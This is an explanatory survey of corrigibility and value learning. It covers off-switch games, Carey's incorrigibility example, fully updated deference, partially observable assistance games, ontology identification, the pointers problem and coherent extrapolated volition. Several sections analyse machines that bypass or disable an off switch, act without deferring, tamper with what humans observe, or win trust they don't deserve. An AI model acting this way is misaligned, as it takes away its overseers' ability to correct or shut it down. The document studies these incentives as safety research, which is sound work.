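The tolerable error rate can be tiny if a wrong refusal does much more harm than a wrong approval. In an example Neth adapts from Russell, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's utility for her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so booking has an expected utility of 40. Deferring to Alice has an expected utility of 40.5 if her answer is always right, but if it is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking.

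Rob still has no reason to avoid hearing what she says. Suppose her answer is wrong 2% of the time and she says no. There is then about a 16% chance that she would like the hotel. Booking it is worth 45 on average if she would like it and −5 if she wouldn't. Its overall expected value is still about 2.8, so Rob would book anyway if he could choose after hearing her answer. Good's theorem gives the machine a reason to listen to people, but not necessarily to do what they say, which deferring also requires.

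Neth accepts that Rob is right to book if the hotel really is such a good bet, provided the machine's prior, meaning the probabilities it starts with, is sensible. But people turned to uncertain machines because they couldn't write down the right utility function, and the right prior may be just as hard to write down.

### Carey's sign error

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows what can happen when the machine's model of the human contains a mistake. In his example, the human is equally likely to be either of two kinds. A risky action is worth 2 to the first kind and −50 to the second, and a safe action is worth 1 to both. The human knows which kind she is and tells the machine what to do. In 10% of cases, a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the machine calculates that the risky action is worth 54 to the second kind.

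The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever she says, because it thinks that this is better for both kinds of human. Her instructions can tell it which kind she is, but they can't tell it about the wrong sign. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the expected utility is

0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × (−50) = −1.05.

Letting the human order a shutdown doesn't help, because shutting down is worth 0 and the faulty machine assigns the risky action a value of at least 2. This is consistent with the off-switch theorem, which requires the machine to give some probability to the action being bad. The faulty machine gives that possibility zero probability, even though it is uncertain about what kind of human it is dealing with.

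If the programmers instead hard-code the machine to obey any shutdown instruction, the human can order the safe action and shut the machine down if it does something else. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. However, a faulty machine will bypass the point where she could shut it down if it can find a way. Carey also considers rewarding the machine for shutting down. If the reward is large, even a machine that works properly shuts down. If the reward only matches what the machine would otherwise expect to get, a trivial benefit from avoiding the switch is enough to make the machine avoid it.

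Carey argues that people need an off switch most when their other precautions have failed. A switch that works only if the whole prior is right doesn't protect them in that case. He would prefer one that depends on a small component that engineers can verify.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that deference may not last even without a programming error, because the machine can learn about its target in other ways than by letting people switch it off. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes a machine with three candidate functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃. It starts to maximise U₁ and sees its programmers walk towards the off switch. It concludes that U₁ is wrong and gives U₂ and U₃ a probability of one half each. The following numbers, which are made up, show its options:

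| What the machine does | Utility if U₂ is right | Utility if U₃ is right | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises U₂ | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Maximises U₃ | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Aims for a compromise | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Shuts down and leaves things to people | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Stays on, finds out which is right, then maximises it | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Without the last option, the machine shuts down because people, though less capable than it is, know which function is right. Adding that option makes the machine stay on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted this limitation. In their game, the human's decision is the only source of information, and a machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

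If U₂ or U₃ is what people want, they are better off when the machine stays on. The danger is that people want something that isn't among the candidates. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a machine that is sure people want the universe full of paperclips but doesn't know which colour they like. It asks, they say red, and it kills everyone and makes red paperclips. The machine was uncertain about its target and learned from the answer, but nothing people could say would have made it doubt that they wanted paperclips.

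Arbital uses T for the function the machine will have once it has learned everything it expects to learn. A machine that can foresee that it will end up with T will protect, from the start, its chance to maximise T. It will also resist people who want to change its prior, for the same reason that Dewey's value learner has nothing to gain from replacing its evidence rule.

Making the target impossible to learn doesn't solve the problem. In the example, the machine shuts down only if it believes people would act differently depending on whether U₂ or U₃ is right. But if they would, it can learn which is right by watching them. If they wouldn't, it has little reason to defer to them, and will maximise the average of the two functions.

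The objection assumes that the machine can learn without doing much damage. If it expected to do 50 units of damage before it found the right function, staying on would be worth only 50 and it would shut down. A machine that still has much to learn, and is likely to do damage while learning, may therefore defer for a while.

### Russell's replies

Astral Codex Ten also published an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell replied that the machine could become certain of a terrible function only if its designers had given every better one probability zero. With a broad prior, it would keep learning, act cautiously and ask permission. Yudkowsky answered that a machine can stop learning before it is certain, once it no longer expects further evidence to be worth gathering. He expects any rule people can currently state to leave the machine far from human values at that point.

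A broad prior solves the problems in Carey's example and the paperclip example, but it can't do everything Russell wants. Even unlimited data about a person's behaviour would fit many utility functions, as with Ann's tea and coffee, so the machine's assumptions about how people choose will still affect which one it learns.

Russell added that a small error in the prior might not matter. If the machine maximised a function that gave people 99.9% of the utility they could have had, they would probably still be much better off than without its help. This is true, but Russell measures the error by the result of maximising the function. Cross and colleagues showed that a function can match people's values in almost every state and still be disastrous to maximise, so designers couldn't confirm that the error was small in Russell's sense by testing how often the function matches people's values.

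His most direct reply was that "keep observing" is also an action, so the machine could propose it and wait for an answer, as in the original game. But in the table, staying on to learn is better than shutting down under both remaining candidates, so the machine would expect anyone who knew her own utility function to agree. If it thought people were likely to switch it off anyway, it would have to regard this as a mistake, and it would do better not to ask.

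The two also disagreed about how much it helps to specify a learning procedure instead of a function. Russell compared this to writing down an algorithm for square roots, which is progress over guessing the square root of a huge number. Yudkowsky agreed that the right procedure is probably much simpler than the function it would find, but said this simplicity wouldn't make a machine with the wrong procedure any easier to switch off. Both points seem right, so value learning can make the target easier to specify without protecting people from a bad specification.

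### When each side has private information

The human in the original game knows everything that the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and find that a machine may bypass even a perfectly rational human whose utility function it shares. In their example, a woman wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The machine has code that works on just one of the versions, and only the machine knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it has the following utilities:

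| Her system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the machine always defers, she should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. This gives an expected utility of 1. They do better if the machine runs code for version 1.0 without asking and defers only when it has code for version 2.0, for an expected utility of (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. If the machine could tell her which code it had, she could make the right decision every time. Deferring would then be worth 2, and the machine would have no reason to bypass her.

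Garber and colleagues prove that if the human knows everything the machine knows, at least one best policy is for the machine to always defer. If the machine knows everything she knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving her more information can make it defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the best policy is to always defer if she can see only the first digit. If she can see the whole number, the machine should run one kind of code without asking and defer on the other. She can then infer from a request which kind it has, and allow that code on exactly the versions where it works. Adding one more message that the machine can send her can also make it defer less.

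The human is better off in these examples, as measured by the shared utility function, when the machine bypasses her. Garber and colleagues are still concerned, because the function in such a model may leave out some of what she cares about. They also find that if she doesn't consider what a request implies, knowing more can leave her worse off, so the machine may prefer her to know less. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies games in which each player can affect what the other observes. Garber and colleagues cite it as showing that an assistant can have an incentive to tamper with what the human sees.

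*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) subtracts utility for asking and for overseeing. In the first example, deferring to a human who always decides correctly is worth 4 more than acting. Suppose that asking subtracts 1 every time and that the human stepping in subtracts another 8 in the 40% of cases where the action is bad. The expected loss is 1 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.2, which exceeds the gain of 4, so the machine should act without asking.

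### What the human's decision is evidence of

A person who switches a machine off may know that its plan is bad, or she may have made a mistake or lack a fact that the machine has. The machine's evidence rule determines how much weight it gives to each explanation, and therefore whether it has a reason to let her switch it off. *The Veto Variable* makes deference conditional on the machine having well-calibrated uncertainty about its objective and treating human interventions as sufficiently rational signals of that objective.

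Her decision can change the probabilities of the candidate functions, but it can't add a function that the prior leaves out or correct the evidence rule. The target of such a machine is therefore whatever function its prior and its model of people would lead it to after all the evidence is in. That function may differ from the human's utility function, even if it is called that. People who suspect a mistake in the prior or the model need an off switch that doesn't depend on either.

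Some researchers have looked for such a reason outside value learning. *The Veto Variable* describes a proposal by Elliott Thornley for an agent that has no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time. This requires incomplete preferences but no uncertainty about the objective. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, across a broad class of environments, no agent that maximises the discounted sum of a single reward function can meet all the usual requirements of corrigibility. It proposes several reward functions in a strict order of priority, with those for safety ahead of the one for the task. Both proposals give up the idea that a single utility function should guide everything the machine does.

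## The orange and the diamond maker: when the events themselves change

The value learners in the previous sections know from the start which events can occur, and are unsure only about how good those events are. People often discover that what they took for one option is several, or that something they cared about doesn't exist. London and Mohseni use the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, in which an agent ranks events directly, to work out what someone can gain by noticing new distinctions.

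### An orange with two uses

In their example, adapted from the negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes*, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange in the wild and both claim it. They can share it or fight over it. It looks as if anything one of them gains the other must lose, and each thinks that sharing and fighting are equally good. Then they think about why they want the orange. The arborist wants the seeds, to grow more trees, and the baker wants the rind for his pastries. With made-up utilities, their situation looks like this:

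| What happens | Utility for the arborist | Utility for the baker |
|---|---|---|
| They fight | 0 | 0 |
| They share, and she gets the fruit | 3 | 3 |
| They share, and she gets the rind | −3 | −3 |
| They share, either way with equal probability | 0 | 0 |

At first they saw only the first and last rows. Now both prefer to share, with the fruit going to her. An AI acting for the arborist would have had no reason to choose sharing over fighting if it had learned her utilities before she thought about the rind.

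London and Mohseni call this change refinement. It splits an act A into A ∧ B₁ and A ∧ B₂, where B₁ and B₂ are propositions the agent hadn't considered, and exactly one of them is true whenever A is. The agent can still consider the old act, because it is the union of the new ones. London and Mohseni treat the discovery of a new option the same way. If the agent's list of acts includes "do something else", thinking of something else to do refines that act.

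### The reflection principle

Someone who hasn't refined an act yet doesn't know what she will find, but she can have expectations about it. Let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities she will give the two parts, and p₁ and p₂ their probabilities. London and Mohseni require that

U₀(A) = E[(p₁u₁ + p₂u₂)/(p₁ + p₂)],

where U₀(A) is the act's present utility and E is the average over everything she thinks refinement might reveal. The fraction is the expected utility of A after refinement. So the act's present utility must equal the utility she expects it to have once she has thought about it. If the arborist expected reflection to raise the utility of sharing from 0 to 2 on average, she should value sharing at 2 already.

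Refinement can also change how probable an act seems. Suppose she gives A and its only alternative a probability of 0.5 each, but on reflection the two parts of A seem to deserve 0.4 and 0.3. With the alternative's 0.5, these add up to 1.2, so she divides each number by 1.2, which gives A about 0.58 and the alternative about 0.42. The philosopher Richard Bradley's earlier account of growing awareness keeps the ratios between the old probabilities fixed. London and Mohseni require only that she doesn't expect them to move in a particular direction.

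### When refining an act pays

Their main theorem is that refining one of the agent's best acts has a strictly positive expected value. It assumes the reflection principle, and also that

- refinement costs nothing;
- the decision to refine is not itself evidence about anything else;
- the agent's uncertainty about the results is continuous, so that the two parts have exactly equal utility with probability zero;
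- she can choose either part once she has distinguished them.

The proof is that after refinement, the agent can get at least the larger of u₁ and u₂. Without refinement she gets an average of the two, and by the reflection principle the average she expects is the act's present utility. The larger of two different numbers is always higher than an average that gives weight to both.

Suppose an act and its only alternative are both worth 0. Refinement will reveal that the act has two equally likely parts, one worth 1 and the other −1, but the agent doesn't know yet which is which. Choosing the act now is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. If she refines it first, she can pick the good part and get 1, so refinement is worth 1. (Her uncertainty in this example isn't continuous, but the proof needs only some chance that the parts differ.)

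There is no gain if she can't choose between the parts. For example, the act might be taking a new job, and the parts might be that her manager turns out to be kind or harsh. She can now think about the two cases separately, but taking the job still gives her one or the other with equal probability, so it is still worth 0.

Refinement can still help her if she might learn from it that the job as a whole is better or worse than she thought. That benefit is the ordinary value of information in Good's theorem, whereas the gain in the earlier example came from a new choice.

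The theorem measures the gain by the utilities she has after refinement, and the reflection principle doesn't guarantee that she should trust them. Suppose the two parts are equally good for her, and a salesman picks one at random and convinces her that it is worth 1 and the other −1. The average is still 0, so the principle holds and the theorem counts a gain of 1, although she has gained nothing. To rule this out, we must assume that she is right to trust her later utilities for each part, not only for the act as a whole. An AI that helped people refine their values could likewise influence which distinctions they noticed and how they felt about them.

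Thinking also takes time. London and Mohseni consider a series of refinements that each cost the same and bring smaller and smaller gains. The best policy is to continue as long as the next gain is at least as large as the cost. If the gains are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 and each refinement costs 0.2, the agent should stop after three, with a net gain of 1.15. (Their printed formula stops after two, apparently because it numbers the gains from zero.)

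They regard refinement as learning about values rather than facts, and conclude that agents should treat their utility functions as "provisional hypotheses". The orange example isn't a clear case of this, because the arborist may have always wanted seeds and overlooked a way to divide the fruit, which is a fact about her options. The theorem holds on either interpretation, since in Jeffrey's theory the utility of an act already depends on what the agent believes about it.

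### Conflicting values, games and bargains

Refinement can sometimes settle a choice when the agent can't weigh its values against each other. For the woman choosing between law and teaching, law has utility 7 by security and 4 by purpose, and teaching has 4 and 8. Suppose she realises that there are two kinds of legal career and that she is equally likely to end up in either. Public-interest law has 8 by security and 9 by purpose, while corporate law has 6 and −1. These average to the old 7 and 4, but public-interest law is better than teaching by both values, so she no longer has to weigh purpose against security. London and Mohseni prove that refinement has a positive probability of resolving a dilemma in this way. However, their theorem assumes that the agent already gives some probability to finding an option that is best by both values, so the result adds little to that assumption.

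They also study zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a woman and a man each show heads or tails. She wins 1 from him if the coins match, and he wins 1 from her if they don't. Each should pick heads or tails with equal probability, and each then gets 0 on average. Now she notices two ways of showing heads, one worth 0.2 more to her than she had thought and the other 0.2 less. His payoffs stay the same, so the game is no longer zero-sum. She stops using the worse way. In the new equilibrium, he shows heads 45% of the time, she gets 0.1 on average, and he still gets 0.

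London and Mohseni go further and claim that if one player refines an act, and this changes both players' payoffs by small independent amounts that average zero, then both can expect to gain in the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Their argument is convincing only for the player who refines. If the better way of showing heads also changes the other player's payoff by 0.2, up or down with equal probability, he gains or loses 0.1, which averages zero. Their estimate of the main effect on him is also zero. They then argue that the players share any gain in total payoff by moving to a better equilibrium, but this game has only one equilibrium. They acknowledge that the result fails if the players believe every refinement will preserve the conflict, as it would in chess or poker.

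Both sides can do better by bargaining. London and Mohseni use the Nash bargaining solution, the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over having no agreement. Suppose the fruit accounts for 0.8 of the orange's value to the arborist and the rind for 0.2, and the reverse holds for the baker. If they can only divide the whole orange, the solution is half each, with gains of 0.5 and a product of 0.25. If they can divide the fruit and the rind separately, she takes all the fruit and he takes all the rind, which raises both gains to 0.8 and the product to 0.64. These gains would be larger if their tastes differed more.

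The general theorem is that both parties' expected gains rise if their tastes might differ. The proof assumes that neither party can lose when more agreements become possible, but the Nash solution doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the best agreement gives each party 0.75, and refinement adds one that gives them 1 and 0.7. The product of the two values rises from 0.5625 to 0.7, so the solution moves to the new agreement and the second party loses 0.05. Refinement might still help both on average, but the proof would have to show that gains outweigh losses like this one.

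### Diamonds without basic carbon

After a refinement, the old act is still the union of the new ones, and its utility still constrains theirs. There may be no such link if we learn that the world is made of different things from those we believed in. *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) asks how to specify a program that would make as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. Yudkowsky chose diamond because its definition seems exact. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms.

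LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *ontology identification* explains why this is still hard. An ontology here is the set of things and states that an agent's model of the world contains. Programmers who know atomic physics but not nuclear physics might build an agent whose model represents a carbon atom as a basic object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms it is bound to. The agent's utility function counts the type 6 objects bound to exactly four others of the same type. If the agent then learns that atoms consist of smaller particles, its best model of the world will no longer contain basic objects of type 6.

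People would say that a carbon atom is really a six-proton nucleus and its electrons, and would go on making diamonds. *Ontology identification* calls this step utility rebinding and reports that nobody has a formula for it.

An agent that could consider only universes made of basic atoms would explain the results of quantum experiments by supposing that it lived in an atomic universe with an enormous computer. The computer would simulate quantum physics and control what the agent saw. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the simulation, and it isn't clear what it would do to achieve this.

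We can describe this agent either as believing that quantum universes are impossible or as believing in them but not caring what happens there. Suppose it assigns probability 0.999 to a quantum universe and 0.001 to the computer in an atomic universe, but assigns utility 0 to every quantum outcome. One action makes a million diamonds if the universe is quantum and none otherwise, so its expected utility is 0. Another makes one basic diamond if the computer exists, so its expected utility is 0.001. The agent takes the second action, as it would if it gave the quantum universe probability zero.

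Rebinding can require a judgment about values even when it seems easy. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same chemical bonds as the most common kind of carbon, but it has two more neutrons. The old utility function can't settle whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts, because the old model had no neutrons. *Ontology identification* compares this to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees. Someone who used to value whole human minds learns that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have only some of those parts. Any new definition of a person in terms of the parts will imply an answer about chimpanzees, whether or not anyone intended one.

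The problem could arise long before an agent discovered anything new about what diamonds consist of. The agent might find a more efficient way to represent them, and its utility function would then refer to a representation it no longer used.

### De Blanc's map between models

De Blanc (2011) made an early attempt at a formula in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent has an ontological crisis when it replaces its model with one in which its goal may not be well defined. A utility function on the agent's own perceptions would stay well defined, but de Blanc rejects that option because it is only a proxy for what designers want, which is much the same reason Dewey rejected reward.

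He considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent perceives something that depends on that state. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ contains the probabilities of moving between states. Another matrix, A, contains the probability of each perception in each state. We write T₀ and A₀ for the old model and T₁ and A₁ for the new one.

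The method looks for a map φ that takes each new state s to a probability distribution over old states t. The new utility function is then

U₁(s) = Σ φ(t|s) U₀(t),

so the utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states it corresponds to. To find φ, de Blanc also uses a map ψ in the other direction, and chooses the pair so that each model can simulate the other as well as possible. For example, we can start in a new state, translate it into the old model with φ, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back with ψ. This should give nearly the same answer as predicting the effect in the new model. The two models should also predict the same perceptions. Formally, φ and ψ minimise

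Σₓ D(T₁ˣ‖ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀‖A₁ψ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the second set of probabilities predicts the first. It is zero when they are the same. (The printed formula has an extra matrix in each term about perceptions, which doesn't fit the dimensions. The version here follows de Blanc's description in words.)

In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four squares. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. A program searched for the best maps from ten random starting points, and its best result was roughly this:

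| New square | Old square it corresponds to | Utility if the goal was old square 4 | Utility if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc tested only the goal of standing at the right end, and the agent still goes there, as most people would expect. The last column applies the same map to a different goal and gives a more doubtful result. In the old corridor, square 3 was both the third from the left and the second from the right. In the new corridor these are different squares, and the map favours the second from the right. We can't tell from the models which one the designer had in mind.

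De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and presents it as a way to open the discussion. It works only for models that have finitely many states and share the same actions and perceptions, and it is too slow for large models. The search can also get stuck on a map that isn't the best one. The method always returns some map, even if the old model has no good counterpart in the new one. A high remaining divergence could serve as a warning, but de Blanc doesn't give a threshold.

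Another difficulty would remain even with unlimited computing power. Suppose a model includes a person in a sealed room who is either happy or unhappy, and nothing the agent can ever perceive depends on which. A map that swaps the two states fits as well as one that preserves them, since both give the same predictions about perceptions and actions. So the method could reverse the agent's concern for that person. People do care about others they will never hear from, and this matters even when nobody replaces a model.

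### The pointers problem

*Values*, an online article about the theory of agents, points out that two agents in the same world will usually model it differently. A value learner therefore has a version of de Blanc's problem from the start, because a person's utility function refers to things in her model and the learner has its own. The AI researcher John Wentworth describes this version in *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020).

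He imagines an AI that shows him pictures from different possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that the pictures barely cover. He doesn't notice it and ranks that world as high as a peaceful one. In another, he sees mass graves on the news and ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that he wants genocides to stay out of the news.

The AI should clearly care about what is happening, not about a person's estimate of it. But suppose the person wants ghosts to be happy, and not just to believe that they are, even though there are no ghosts. People's values seem to depend both on the real state of the world and on things that may exist only in their models.

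To make the problem precise, Wentworth supposes that a person is a perfectly rational maximiser of expected utility. The person's model of the world contains latent variables, which she doesn't observe but uses to explain what she does observe. For example, she sees patterns of light and infers that there is a tree, or that a friend is happy. Her utility function mostly depends on these latent variables, some of which may match nothing in the world. She may never work out the values of other latent variables, and all the data she ever gets may not determine them. The pointers problem is to find which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to her latent variables, and to say what "correspond" means.

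This is another reason it's hard to infer values from behaviour. Ann's choice of tea was ambiguous because we didn't know how she chose. Wentworth's person always chooses correctly, but her choices depend only on her estimates, and we can't learn from them how much she cares about people her actions won't affect.

Asking her to rank the AI's possible actions doesn't solve the problem either. She can't predict all their effects, and some of the actions may not fit into her model. Wentworth's example is how people before modern science would have judged genetic engineering. The AI will make bad predictions if it uses her model, but if it uses its own, the inputs of her utility function may be undefined.

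He thinks there is hope for some cases. "Tree" describes a pattern that occurs in many places, and examining one tree tells us something about others. An alien with a very different model could discover the same pattern because it is useful for prediction.

### Ways to find the counterpart

*Natural Latents* (2025) develops a similar idea about useful patterns into two conditions on a variable. Once we know the variable, one part of the data gives no further information about another part, and we can work out the variable from either part alone. The bias of a coin is nearly such a variable. Given the bias, the first ten thousand tosses give no information about the next ten thousand, and either set is enough to estimate the bias closely. The paper argues that these conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that two agents can translate between their latent variables. If an old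 theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, someone who relied on such variables could be sure that those variables would still have counterparts in a new theory.

This might help an agent whose goal is to keep a room at a fixed temperature, which is de Blanc's example of a goal that becomes unclear when quantum physics replaces classical physics. Temperature is a good candidate for such a variable because we can measure it in any corner of the room. But the guarantee covers only some of what people value. A friend's private unhappiness may leave a trace in only one part of the data, so we couldn't infer it from the other parts. Even where translation is possible, the agents have to find out which words refer to which variables.

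*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a definition of translation that a program could check in simple cases. Each ontology describes a possible course of events ξ by a list of numbers, one for each feature it recognises. If λ(ξ) is the person's list and μ(ξ) is the AI's, a linear translation is a linear function Ψ such that

Ψ(μ(ξ)) = λ(ξ) for every ξ.

For example, the person's measure of someone's depression might be half the AI's measure of poor sleep plus half its measure of low mood. No function Ψ can work if two courses of events look the same to the AI but differ in a feature the person recognises.

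*Ontology identification* discusses ways to find diamonds in a model whose structure we don't know in advance. One is to restrict the agent to models that people can search, such as networks of causes and effects, and to write a program that recognises diamond by its description and could run again whenever the model changed. The description would have to be specific enough to exclude silicon crystals, for example, whose atoms are also bound to four others of their own kind. The programmers would also have to guess how the agent's model would represent atoms and bonds. The best model might be a network that simulated some other program.

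Another way is to define diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. This could pick out the wrong cause, and *ontology identification* mentions that a distant superintelligence might deliberately make itself the most probable cause of what the agent sees.

The agent could also ask its programmers what counts as a diamond. This seems sensible for cases like carbon-14, but the agent also needs a definition of "programmer". If it defines programmers as being made of basic carbon atoms, and then learns that carbon atoms aren't basic, it may conclude that it has no programmers.

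### Depression and ghosts

Demski (2021) argues in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, a follow-up to Wentworth's post, that translation is not quite the right goal. He uses the example of depression, which people usually talk about as a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but which many psychologists think is a group of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose people want to eliminate depression and can understand it only as a single condition, while an AI models the separate problems and has no variable for depression.

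The AI shouldn't aim to convince people that it has cured depression, and it would do a poor job if it used their model. Even the best translation may be a bad one. If someone believes that two people could have all the same symptoms while only one is depressed, then under the definition above, their model has a feature that no function of the symptoms can reproduce.

Demski proposes that the AI should use models that people believe would track what they care about. We often trust an expert's judgment of how depressed someone is more than our own, even if we don't understand the expert's theory. Similarly, people could come to believe that the AI's estimates are closely related to the truth about depression. The AI must not aim for estimates that match people's own, because it could achieve that by deceiving them.

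Unlike de Blanc's method, this gives the person a say in how the AI replaces her model. It also makes the result depend on whom she trusts, and an AI could gain trust it didn't deserve. Demski accepts that the standard is subjective. If depression isn't a single thing, there is no independent fact about how severe it is, and people have to decide what counts as a better way to track it.

He also explains why ghosts are a problem. If someone merely hopes that any ghosts are happy, then learning that there are none gives her nothing to worry about. But suppose that she and everyone she knows try to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and that this is how they justify honesty, hard work and not killing relatives. On learning that there are no ghosts, she might

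- keep these values and drop the explanation;
- drop everything she had justified by ghosts, and keep pleasure, beauty and dancing;
- try to work out which values she would have had anyway, and which ones the belief in ghosts had distorted.

If she already knows how she would react, the AI can learn that reaction as part of her values. Demski thinks the hard case is when she doesn't trust her reaction and would want to think it over carefully, as a wiser person might, before anyone treated it as what she values.

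Even if we describe this change as a refinement, a rule like London and Mohseni's reflection principle doesn't determine the new utilities. Before the discovery, a diamond maker might have assigned some probability and a utility of 0 to the event "the world is made of things I haven't thought of". Afterwards it could split that event into a world with many six-proton lattices and a world with few. If the two are equally likely, the rule requires only that their utilities average 0. It allows utilities of 1 and −1, which would lead the agent to make what we call diamonds, but also −1 and 1, which would lead it to destroy them.

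## Functions defined by what people would conclude on reflection

A designer could build an AI to maximise whatever utility function a person would arrive at after thinking for a long time under ideal conditions. Someone who has stopped believing in ghosts, for example, may want that time to think before anyone decides what she values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this indirect normativity. The designer specifies the function by a description, much as "the tallest person born in 1950" picks out somebody even if nobody knows who it is.

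### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives an early and influential description of this approach. In its first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would choose after improvements such as learning where the diamond is.

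Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should begin by acting on what people would want if they

- knew more, as in Fred's case;
- thought faster, and so noticed better ways to get what they want;
- were closer to the people they wish to be;
- had matured further in one another's company.

Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve, and says he is doing it to stop Steve from hurting people. An AI that could examine Fred's mind might find that he hates Steve and made up the reason. It might also find that he thinks hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by the plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky would then leave the murder out of Fred's extrapolated volition, because it conflicts with the person Fred wishes to be.

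Three quantities affect how far the AI should trust an extrapolation. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, as when there is a 30% chance that the person will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when the person would refuse a banana if they had one and complain if they didn't.

Volitions cohere when many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree. A strong, clear wish of 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled wish of 60%, so this isn't a majority vote. The AI should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but probably does justify stopping them from destroying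 the cheesecakes they have.

By the time he finished the paper, Yudkowsky had doubts about building these rules into the first version. The AI's first task is to find out what procedure people would want to replace that version, and a rule that requires wide agreement could make a bad starting point hard to change. People might want a different way of extrapolating, a legislature, or no AI at all. So the result need not be a utility function, and Yudkowsky remarks that human psychology is not based on one.

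### Christiano's long deliberation

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, wanted a precise specification of a goal. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post that criticises the proposal, describes how he defines the target. In outline, the proposal has four steps:

1. Make a mathematical model of one person's brain, which determines what she would think and write in any surroundings.
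2. Specify surroundings, also in mathematical terms, in which she would spend centuries thinking about what is good, with powerful tools to help her.
3. Let U be the utility function she would settle on.
4. Have the AI choose the action with the highest expected value of U.

The first three steps amount to a program that would print the utilities if it ran for an extremely long time. Nobody has to run it, since its output is definite either way. The approach is attractive because the designers can leave unsolved philosophical problems to someone with plenty of time to work on them.

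Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* similarly defines U(w) as how good the writer would judge the world w to be after an idealised process of reflection. It argues that people could leave decision theory to an AI as well, so they would not have to decide in advance what it means to calculate the expected value of U given that the AI takes a particular action, a question on which Jeffrey and Joyce disagree.

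Christiano claimed that his definition was, as far as he knew, the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't consider it an adequate way to control an AI.

### Acting on an answer nobody has computed

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. That number is easy to define and to estimate, though no computer could find it by counting. By the prime number theorem, about one in every 8.8 × 10²⁹ numbers in that range is prime, and the error in this estimate is a tiny fraction of the total.

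A single digit of π is harder to estimate, but an agent can still act sensibly on its uncertainty. Nobody has computed the digit in decimal place 10¹⁰⁰. Each of the ten digits makes up about a tenth of the known places, so it is reasonable to give each a probability of 0.1. A bet that pays 10 if the digit is 7 is then worth 1, and a bet that pays 10 if it isn't is worth 9. An agent can choose between the bets without calculating the digit. (Standard probability theory doesn't quite allow this. The digit follows from the definition of π, so the theory gives the true answer probability 1. Logical induction, which Demski prefers, is one theory for reasoners who can't work out everything that follows from what they know.)

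An AI could treat the result of Christiano's deliberation in the same way. Suppose it has three plans and forecasts how the person would rate the results, from 0 to 100, after her centuries of thought:

| Plan | Forecast of her rating | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the solar system into paperclips | 0, almost certainly | About 0 |
| Eradicate malaria | 70 with probability 0.9, 40 with probability 0.1 | 67 |
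| Rebuild society to the AI's own design | 100 with probability 0.4, 0 with probability 0.6 | 40 |

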